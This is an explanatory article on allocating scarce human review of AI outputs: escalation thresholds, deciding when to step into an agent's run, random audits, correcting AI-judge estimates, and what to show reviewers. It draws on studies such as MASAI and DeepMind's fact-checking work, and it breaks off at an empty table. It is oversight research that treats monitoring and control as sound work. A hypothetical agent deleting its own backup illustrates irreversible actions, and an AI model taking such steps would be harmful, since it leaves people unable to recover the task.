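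A fixed threshold lacks this adjustment, so the queue grows in weeks when more cases than usual cross it. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and one reviewer clears them in varying times. The average time from arrival to verdict is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If the reviewer can clear 100 cases a day and 80 arrive, the average is 0.05 days, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 95 arrivals it is about an hour and a half, and with 99 it is a full day. By then an engineer may already have followed the summary to the wrong server. The agent should therefore rank cases by how much a review will still help when a reviewer reaches them.

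### Intervention advantage for agents in mid-task

Stepping in while an AI agent is still working changes what happens next, so the agent's chance of failure is an even poorer guide here than it is for finished summaries. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage as

expected utility if someone steps in now − expected utility if the agent continues.

Suppose two agents are repairing databases and each has an 80% chance of failing. A successful repair is worth 100 and a person's time costs 10. One agent still has a backup, so a person could rescue 60% of the runs that would otherwise fail, and the advantage of involving a person is 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 38. The other agent has already deleted its backup, so a person could rescue only 5% of those runs. The advantage is then −6, and the person should work on something else.

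Such cases often differ in whether the action can be undone. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. Waiting gives the supervisory agent more evidence about whether help is needed, but the overseen agent may take an irreversible step in the meantime. The best time to ask a person is therefore often just before such a step, and the overseen agent has to pause until the answer arrives. Claude Code's automatic approval system also decides before actions run. A cruder option is to deny the overseen agent whole classes of irreversible actions from the start, which limits the damage when the risk scores are unreliable.

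Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much utility is lost by ignoring the effect of stepping in. They replayed runs in ALFWorld, the simulated household, up to a chosen moment and then tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, or giving up. They used the results to train one model to predict failure and another to predict the utility of handing over. Both models used the same 26 inputs and the same method for turning a score into a decision. Compared with the best option in hindsight, the model trained on failure lost an average of 0.51 in utility, and the one trained on handing over lost 0.09.

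The failure scores did not separate moments when handing over was best from moments when giving up was best, but this was not because they predicted failure poorly. Among moments with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together along the scale. Recalibration can't separate them because it changes the scores without changing their order. Recalibrating another score, the agent's confidence, reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

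They then tested the approach on 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called.

| Rule for handing over | Runs handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| High chance of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of stepping in | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

Always calling the stronger model did worse than calling it about a third of the time, so the stronger model was evidently not the better choice on every task. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from giving up at the right time. The gain was also much smaller outside ALFWorld. It was close to zero on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was for the same model to check its own answer. The helper was always a program, so the size of the effect with human reviewers is unknown.

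Trying every option from the same moment roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data. In a separate test with four options, running only the quarter of the extra trials where the predictions were least certain kept 92% of the gain. The method needs an environment that the team can replay, which rules out most live systems.

Intervening mid-task can also cause a run that was going well to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small AI critic to predict when an agent would fail. It did this very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Even in the best case, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA from 64% to about 38%.

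The explanation uses the same inequality as the spoil rate above. Stepping in helps only if the failure rate is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs it rescues and d is the share of successful runs it disrupts. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test, one version of the warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. A human reviewer might disrupt far fewer runs than an automatic warning, and a team can check this with a similar pilot before deployment.

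### Learning where people do better than the AI

The expected-benefit rule needs a catch rate for each kind of case. Learning to defer estimates this from data by training a model to predict where people outperform the AI. A simpler rule, which Google DeepMind has tried in an experiment, sends people the cases on which the AI has low confidence, but a person may not do any better on those cases.

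In the version that Lin and colleagues describe, the system either answers a case itself or passes it to a person, who answers it afresh. Passing it on costs the person's expected loss plus a charge for asking. Training looks for the combination of answers and referrals with the lowest total cost. Suppose that the charge for asking is worth 5 percentage points of error:

| Cause of outage | AI wrong | Person wrong | Person wrong, plus charge | Who should answer |
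|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network fault | 30% | 40% | 45% | AI |
| Database fault | 10% | 2% | 7% | Person |

A rule based on the AI's own error rate would send this person the network faults, which are the cases where their review would make things worse.

Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mozannar and Sontag that common confidence-based methods for training such a rule can miss the best one even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag addressed this by treating "ask a person" as one more answer the model can choose.

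The data is a bigger obstacle for a team without an answer key, because each training case needs the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. If the team uses the reviewer's own verdict as the correct answer, the reviewer will never appear to be wrong, and the model will learn to defer too often. The reference judgement must come from another source, such as a second reviewer, a specialist or a later event. The team also needs human answers on some cases that the AI would normally handle alone, or the model can't learn how well people do on them.

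The trained rule is fitted to the reviewers in its training data. Suppose a network engineer takes over as reviewer and is wrong on 15% of network faults and 12% of database faults. Adding the 5-point penalty for asking a person raises these figures to 20% and 17%, so network faults should now go to the engineer and database faults should stay with the AI. The old rule does the opposite, and its confidence scores would not reveal the error.

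A full queue has a similar effect. If delays raise the penalty for asking a person from 5 points to 9, the expected loss on a database fault is 11% with a person and 10% with the AI, yet the rule still sends such faults to a person, which lengthens the queue. Keeping the catch rates and the penalty as separate numbers that the team can update is safer than using a single trained model, even if the model would fit the old data better.

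### Thresholds that guarantee agreement with people

Under any of these rules, the team doesn't know how often a person would have agreed with the verdicts it leaves to AI. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set confidence thresholds that come with a guarantee about this rate of agreement. Their AI judges choose the better of two answers. If a cheap judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case moves to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a team could send the case to a person.

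The system needs a small set of cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on cases above it, and estimates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that upper limit passes the target.

For example, a team might want 90% agreement and accept a 10% risk that the procedure will set the threshold too low. If 100 of the team's marked cases are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 5 of them, the threshold passes, because a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce 5 or fewer disagreements only about 6% of the time, which is below the 10% limit. If the judge disagrees on 6, the threshold fails, because the chance of 6 or fewer is about 12%.

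The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the system would then settle few cases. *Trust or Escalate* therefore introduces a better score. The judge sees a few example verdicts from one person and predicts a verdict, then repeats this with examples from several other people. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer across these predictions. With examples from five people, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on one set of comparisons from 0.22 to 0.10.

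On a test with summaries of online posts, the researchers aimed for 90% agreement and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. It met the target in 91% of them. Choosing the threshold at which GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 90% of the marked cases, with no allowance for chance, met it in only 48%. A stricter target leaves more work for people:

| Target agreement | Settled by AI judges | Left without a verdict |
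|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 4% |
| 80% | 78% | 22% |
| 90% | 56% | 44% |
| 95% | 29% | 71% |

The judges are old, and current ones would probably settle more cases without escalating them. But the trade-off remains, because the method fixes the level of agreement and lets the number of escalations vary, while a review team has fixed hours. The team in the invented workload can review only 5% of cases, so if its task were like this one, it would have to accept an agreement target of roughly 70%.

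When mistakes are rare, a judge can meet a target for agreement with reviewers without catching any mistakes. A judge that passed all 10,000 summaries would agree with a perfect reviewer on the 98% that have no mistakes, which would satisfy a 95% target. The team should instead set a target for the error rate among the summaries that the judge passes, and set it below the base rate of 2%.

The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the marked ones. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of familiar outages and 60% of a new kind, and is equally confident about both. Overall agreement is 91.5% when one case in ten is the new kind, but falls to 81% when four in ten are, and the threshold does not detect the drop. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so the judge can meet it while repeating mistakes that most people make.

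Later work tries to extend such guarantees to agents that take many steps. Lin and colleagues point out that when each step has its own guarantee, the risks add up. If each of 50 steps has at most a 1% risk of error, the best general upper bound on the risk for the whole run is 50%. They describe a method that sets the thresholds for all stages together. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives guarantees for rules that watch an agent and decide when to step in, for example after repeated tool errors. These guarantees cover false alarms and detection, but whether stepping in helps depends on the application, so a team still has to estimate the intervention advantage itself.

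### Field evidence from breast screening

MASAI, a large randomized trial in Swedish breast screening, tested AI triage in routine work. It assigned 53,052 women to AI-supported screening and 52,882 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the triage in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The 7.2% of scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and nearly all the rest went to one. When the software failed to process a scan, two radiologists read it.

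| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The extra cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The software flagged the riskiest 1.2% of scans. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they used their own judgment and recalled only 39% of them.

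*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports the trial's final results. It uses the interval cancers described earlier to assess how many cancers the radiologists missed, because the extra detections don't show this. The trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. The confidence interval allows for a rate up to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met this goal. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

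Ranking by risk score alone suits cancer screening better than most settings. A missed cancer is serious on any scan, and scans probably all take about the same time to read, so ranking by risk gives nearly the same order as ranking by benefit per minute of review. Incident summaries vary much more in how serious a missed error is and how long they take to review.

In the trial, a radiologist read every scan at least once, and the software selected which ones got a second reading. This triage was more cautious than that of the team with 10,000 summaries, which leaves 95% of them unread. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, and radiologists could see its risk scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the triage. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* lists other limits. The trial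 took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it did not assess cost-effectiveness.

A Norwegian study shows how much the delayed cases can change how a triage system is assessed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI system to past scans from 1,254 women with breast cancer. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 93% had the top risk score of 10. Of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, only 40% had the top score, and 23 had the lowest. Some interval cancers grow quickly and may not have been visible on the earlier scan. If only scans with the top score had gone to a person, triage recall would have been 93% if measured only against the cancers radiologists found at screening, but 80% with the interval cancers included.

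## Measuring the error rate with a small number of human checks

Choosing cases by expected benefit puts reviewers' time where it prevents the most harm, but the team learns little about the outputs that nobody reads. In the invented workload, the 24% error rate among the 500 riskiest summaries reflects how the supervisory agent chose them, and reviewing that batch carefully will not reveal the 80 wrong summaries outside it.

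The team could also miss a sudden rise in errors. Suppose an update makes the overseen system omit a second outage from 300 more summaries a week, and the agent gives all of them low risk scores. The base rate rises from 2% to 5%, but reviewers find as many errors in the flagged batch as before. Retraining the agent on their verdicts won't help, because those verdicts cover only the kinds of summary it already flags.

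AI judges can't fill this gap alone. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of one system's outputs and 20% of another's. If the judge is always right, those are the systems' error rates. But if it rejects 5% of sound outputs and only 30% of wrong ones, the same figures imply error rates of 20% and 60%. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that a judge that treats all systems alike can show which of two is better, provided it rejects wrong outputs more often than sound ones. In general, it can't show how often either system is wrong, and adding more such judges doesn't help. The earlier method of estimating accuracy from agreement avoids this problem only by assuming that the judges' mistakes are unrelated.

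### Reserving some checks for a random audit

In a random audit, people review outputs picked by chance, regardless of their risk scores. Suppose the team uses 400 of its 500 weekly checks on the summaries with the highest scores and picks the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,600. The top 400 contain 108 wrong summaries and the other 9,600 contain 92. If reviewers catch 70% of the wrong summaries they check, they catch about 76 a week with the audit, compared with 84 without it.

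One week of auditing gives only a rough measure. Even if reviewers recognise every error they see, the 100 random checks will contain about one wrong summary on average and none in 38% of weeks. If 3% of the unflagged summaries were wrong, 100 checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time. So after a week with no errors found, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, or nearly 290 wrong summaries. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n checks without an error is 3/n.

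Ten weeks of audits add up to 1,000 checks, which cover about ten wrong summaries. If reviewers find exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 45 to 175 wrong summaries a week. This assumes the rate stayed the same throughout.

The team can watch for sudden changes separately, for example by investigating whenever reviewers catch three or more errors in a week's audit. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, this rule would trigger an investigation in about 3% of normal weeks and in just over half of weeks after the update that caused 300 more omissions.

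### Combining cases with different chances of review

To estimate the error rate for all 10,000 summaries, the team has to account for their different chances of review. Every summary in the top 400 was reviewed, while each of the other 9,600 had a 1 in 96 chance of being picked for the audit. The standard method, Horvitz–Thompson estimation, weights each error by 1 divided by the summary's chance of review. An error in the top 400 therefore counts once, and an error in the audit counts 96 times. If reviewers find 108 errors in the top 400 and one in the audit, the estimate is 108 + 96 = 204 errors, an error rate of about 2%.

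A single audit error moves the weekly estimate by 96, so the team should average the estimates over many weeks. The weights also work when the chance of review rises gradually with the risk score, as long as every output has some chance of being reviewed.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem. It audits suspicious tax returns to recover money, and it separately audits random ones to estimate how much tax people underreport. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to combine the two, using data from random audits between 2006 and 2014. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

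| Selection method | Tax recovered | Bias in estimate of underreporting | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The first two rows use a model's predictions to estimate total underreporting, and the third uses weights like those above. The amounts recovered in the first three rows were statistically indistinguishable, so removing the bias cost little or no revenue. But the weighted estimates varied so much that a single one could easily be further from the truth than the biased estimate in the first row. Averaging over several years would reduce this variation but not the first row's bias.

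### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If audits catch 70% of errors, ten weeks of audits would find about seven errors instead of ten. The team can correct for this by dividing the measured error rate by 0.7, but the uncertainty also grows. With seven errors found, the corrected 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.4% to 2.1%. After a week in which audits find no errors, the upper limit rises from about 3% to 4.2%.

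Reviewers may also reject sound summaries. The share they reject is then

catch rate × true error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true error rate).

Solving for the true error rate gives

(share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges.

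Suppose reviewers reject 2% of sound summaries. In 1,000 audit checks they would reject about 27 summaries, 20 of them sound. The formula gives (0.0265 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 1%, which is right. But if the team thought the false-alarm rate was 1%, it would get 2.4%, and if it thought the rate was 3%, a negative number.

Such impossible results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to measure how often AI systems recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of how well the judge handled missing items was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate. If those rates are 30% and 20%, a one-point error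 in the share of items rejected changes the corrected rate by ten points.

When errors are rare, it is better to have a specialist recheck every rejection. This adds only 27 reviews over the ten weeks and removes most of the false alarms, so the team needs to correct only for the catch rate. It can estimate that rate by planting errors, which should be mixed in with ordinary summaries because reviewers may be less alert there than in a batch full of errors. If reviewers caught only half the errors in the audit, the seven they found would mean a total of 14.

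### Prediction-powered inference

A team that has an AI judge can use its grades to make the human checks go further. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe how to do this without trusting the judge. With 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a sound one, the estimated error rate is

average AI grade over all outputs + average of (human verdict − AI grade) over the checked sample.

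The second average corrects for the judge's tendency to be too harsh or too lenient. If the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is. Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s (Mozer, 2026, *PPI is the Difference Estimator*).

For example, suppose the team uses a week's 500 checks on a random sample of all 10,000 summaries, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The AI judge rejects 140 of the 200 wrong summaries and 140 sound ones, for a total of 280, or 2.8%. In the sample, the reviewers find 12 wrong summaries and the judge rejects 19. The human checks alone give an error rate of 12/500, or 2.4%. The formula gives 2.8% + (12 − 19)/500 = 1.4%.

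The true rate is 2%, so the correction went too far. Half the judge's rejections are false alarms, and the sample happened to contain more of them than usual. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the AI grades a weight, λ:

human average + λ × (AI average over all outputs − AI average over the sample).

A weight of 0 removes the judge from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. A weight of 0.5 is about the best for this judge and gives an estimate of 2.4% + 0.5 × (2.8% − 3.8%) = 1.9%.

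The original formula gives a more precise estimate than human checks alone only if the gap between human verdict and AI grade varies less from case to case than the human verdicts do. Here the variance is 0.0199 for the gap and 0.0196 for the verdicts, so using the AI grades makes the estimate slightly less precise. Giving the AI grades a weight of one half lowers the variance to 0.0130, which makes 500 human checks as informative as about 750 without the AI grades.

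With the best weight, the share of human checks saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and AI grades. The correlation in this example is 0.58, which saves 34%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes choosing an automatic grader by this saving instead of by how well it agrees with people. Even a grader that tends to give good work low marks can help, because the weight can be negative. The supervisory agent's risk scores can also serve as the grades. The calibrated scores in the earlier example, 0.24 for 500 summaries and 0.0084 for the rest, would save 13% of the checks.

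These savings assume that the team knows the best weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that estimating it from a small sample can lose more precision than the AI grades add. For normally distributed grades and n human checks, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 checks and 0.10 with 100. Using the same checks to set the weight and to estimate the error rate also makes the confidence interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 checks, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

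Right-or-wrong verdicts have no such simple threshold, but the weight is especially hard to estimate when errors are rare. If a weekly audit finds one wrong summary in 100, the team learns almost nothing about how well the judge tracks errors. The team can instead use earlier weeks' data to fix the weight in advance, since any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased.

Two mistakes can bias the corrected estimate. If reviewers see the AI's verdict before giving their own, they may drift towards it, and the correction will be too small. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had this flaw. The second mistake is applying one correction to groups for which the judge's errors differ. Suppose the judge puts the error rate of both an old and a new version of the overseen system at 3%, when the true rates are 2% and 4%. A single correction moves both estimates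 equally, so the new version will still look as good as the old one. Mozer shows that more human checks don't reduce this bias. The team needs a separate correction for each version, based on checks of that version's output.

### Dividing checks among kinds of task

The team may want a separate error rate for each kind of incident, which raises the question of how many checks each kind should get. The variance of each estimate is A/n, where n is the number of checks and A is the residual variance, the variation in human verdicts that remains after making the best use of the AI grades. One more check reduces A/n by about A/n². If w is the importance of an accurate estimate and c is the cost of a check, the benefit per unit of cost is wA/(cn²). The best division makes this benefit equal for every kind, because otherwise the team could gain by moving checks from one kind to another. The number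 of checks should therefore be proportional to

√(wA/c).

Suppose two kinds of incident are equally important and cost the same to check, but have residual variances of 0.24 and 0.024. If the AI grades were no help, those variances would correspond to error rates of 40% and about 2.5%. The table compares three ways to divide 400 checks between them.

| Rule | Checks for each kind | Sum of the two variances |
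|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200 and 200 | 0.00132 |
| Proportional to variance | 364 and 36 | 0.00132 |
| Proportional to square root of variance | 304 and 96 | 0.00104 |

Dividing the checks in proportion to the variances is no better than an equal split, because it leaves too few checks for the easier kind. The square-root rule gives a total variance 21% lower than an equal split, which would need about 508 checks to match it. If the easier kind were ten times as important, each kind would get 200 checks. If the team wants only one overall error rate, w for each kind is the square of its share of the output.

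The team doesn't know the residual variances when it starts. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a way to learn them while spending the budget. The method first collects three human answers for each task and uses them to estimate the residual variance and the best weight for the AI's predictions. It then calculates the benefit of one more answer for each task, adding a bonus to the variance of tasks with few answers. It collects the next answer for the task with the highest benefit, updates its estimates and repeats.

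The bonus protects against early flukes. If 40% of one kind of output is wrong, the first three checks will find no errors about 22% of the time. The estimated variance would then be zero, and without the bonus that kind might never get another check.

In simulations with 100 tasks, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. Ye and colleagues also tested it on a real survey, treating each of the 68 multiple-choice questions as a task. GPT-4.1-mini predicted how each respondent would answer, and the residual variances ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. On this survey, the method reduced the human answers needed by at most 4.5%. There was less to gain because even perfect knowledge of the variances would have cut the error by only about 9% at 2,000 answers. GPT-4.1-mini also predicted the same answer for every respondent on 21 of the questions, so its predictions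 didn't help there.

With fewer than about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate, mainly because of the yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to such a question were by chance nearly all the same, its estimated variance fell, and the method moved on to other questions while its estimate was still poor. Incident summaries would be especially prone to this. If 2% of summaries of some kind are wrong, the first 24 checks will find no errors about 62% of the time.

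A team with a small audit should therefore start with equal numbers of checks in each group, then adjust for any known differences in importance and cost, which can matter more than the variances. When Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty vary together in the survey data, their method had up to 40% less error than an equal split.

### The limit on what an AI judge can save

An AI judge can replace only some of the team's human checks. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) consider a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades. They prove that to get an equally precise estimate, the team would still need at least half as many human checks as it would without the judge, however many outputs the judge grades. The theorem covers right-or-wrong verdicts, unbiased estimates and samples in which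 every output is equally likely to be selected.

The overseen system in the invented workload makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 summaries, so the limit applies to any judge that makes 200 or more. Here are three judges that make exactly 200:

| Judge | Wrong summaries passed | Sound summaries rejected | Agreement with correct verdicts | Human checks saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 200 | 0 | 98% | 0% |
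| The judge in the example above | 60 | 140 | 98% | 34% |
| Rejects every wrong summary | 0 | 200 | 98% | 49% |

All three agree with the correct verdicts equally often, but their savings range from nothing to almost the maximum. The team should therefore not cut back on human checks just because the agreement rate is high.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how much a judge model could reduce the number of human checks needed on a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot comparisons. With right-or-wrong grades, the reduction was less than a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting judges give probabilities helped, but the reduction was still less than a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded. Those models are now old, but the theorem applies to any model that meets its conditions.

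A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the overseen system can further reduce the number of human checks needed. If it makes half as many mistakes, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Such a judge is plausible for incident summaries if it can read the database logs, because checking a stated time against a log is easier than writing the summary. It is less likely for tasks such as judging research proposals, where checking may be as hard as doing the work.

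To measure the error rate among the 9,600 unflagged summaries to within half a percentage point, the team would need about 1,460 random checks, which would take nearly 15 weeks at 100 a week. A judge no more accurate than the system being overseen could at best cut that to just over seven weeks.

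## Preparing what the reviewer sees

So far, reviewers in the invented workload have recognised 70% of the wrong summaries they open. In practice, this catch rate depends partly on what the supervisory agent shows them. If a better display raised it to 80% without slowing reviewers, they would catch 96 of the 120 wrong summaries in the weekly batch instead of 84. A worse display could lower the rate, even if its information were usually correct.

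### What the agent can show

Suppose a summary lists a memory leak as the cause of an outage, but the agent suspects a full disk. The agent could give the reviewer one or more of the following.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | How it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare output | The summary and the engineer's report | The reviewer forms an independent view | Time may run out before the reviewer reaches the doubtful part |
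| Highlighted passage | The sentence about the memory leak, in red | Effort goes to the likeliest fault | The reviewer may overlook errors elsewhere |
| Evidence | Log entries showing that the disk filled up | The reviewer can judge the source directly | The agent may have picked a one-sided selection |
| Critique | A paragraph on why the stated cause is wrong | It can point out a fault the reviewer wouldn't have looked for | The fault may not exist |
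| Verdict | "Probably wrong" | It is quick to read, and useful if usually right | The reviewer may adopt it without checking |
| Confidence figure | "70% likely to be wrong" | It shows how much weight the verdict deserves | The figure may be miscalibrated, or the reviewer may misuse it |
| Arguments for both sides | A case for the leak and a case for the disk | The reviewer has to consider the alternative | A weak case may look as good as a strong one |

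### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which cases to send to people and what to show them. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference judgement.

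The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with badly formatted output, which left 33 on average. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, for example, the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

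The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without assistance were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote, so relying on them for every sentence would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

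The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and the human verdicts on them were better by 10.8 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives the overall gain of 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 fewer errors out of roughly 236. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

They then tested ten groups of about 72 people each at the same time, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked unassisted, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

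| Display | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

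The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Selected evidence was the only display that clearly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence figure also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone may have too, but the drop in accuracy was small enough to be chance. Offering some raters a bonus of an hour's pay for 80% accuracy did not fix the over-reliance.

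These figures also suggest when a verdict might be worth showing. If the AI is right on a share q of the escalated cases, and people respond as they did here, their accuracy is

79.3q + 64(1 − q) with evidence, and 86q + 45(1 − q) with reasoning and verdicts.

The second is higher only if q is above about 74%. But when q is 75%, both displays give accuracy between 75% and 76%, hardly better than the AI alone. At higher values of q, the AI alone does best. So there is almost no range of q in which showing people the verdict is best. Jain and colleagues also tried giving people fuller displays on cases of moderate confidence, but this did not improve overall accuracy either.

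A larger round with the evidence display collected enough ratings for a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% in the first round to 91.3%. However, people who had taken part before could join the larger round, so practice may explain some of the difference.

A later wave supports that suspicion. Unassisted raters were now right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing evidence did not significantly improve on this, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. When the AI's verdicts were combined with majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display. The best support for showing evidence is therefore the simultaneous comparison of ten groups, and it applies to people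 fairly new to the task.

Every display also made people slower. They took the longest with search results alone, and they took much longer with selected evidence than with no assistance. A team should therefore measure the benefit of evidence per minute of review, not per case.

### Evidence, explanations and confidence figures

Evidence helps only if reviewers read it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, along with two source documents they could open on the same screen. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier research the paper cites, people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

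Some participants also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty. A little over half of those who saw an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. But the explanations had no significant effect on how often people relied on the AI. Overall, participants used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. These results don't contradict the harm that Jain and colleagues found, because everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's verdict, so there was no comparison group without it.

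Participants did not know where the documents came from, and some found passages more credible just because they contained statistics. An agent that quotes a figure about an outage should therefore say whether the figure came from the database log or from an engineer's memory.

Seeing the evidence can also keep reviewers from counting it twice. Suppose a reviewer reads the engineer's report and puts the odds that a memory leak caused the outage at 3 to 1. The agent reads the same report and gives the same odds. If neither has any other information, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A reviewer who treats the agent's view as independent would multiply the two odds and get 9 to 1, or 90%. If the agent shows the evidence behind its view, the reviewer can see that they have already taken it into account.

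In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the economist Alex Moehring describes this mistake in radiology, where the doctor and the AI look at the same X-ray. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists who saw its prediction did worse than those who had no AI information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the problem mathematically. When the AI's information partly overlaps with the person's, withholding a weak AI's view can be best, while a strong enough AI's view is worth showing despite the double counting.

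In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether each of 30 statements was true, and showed them an AI's calibrated probability that it was. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave 50%. But when the AI was confident, people were less accurate than the AI because they sometimes overruled it.

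From these results, Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of several arrangements:

| Who decides | AI's figure hidden | AI's figure shown |
|---|---|---|
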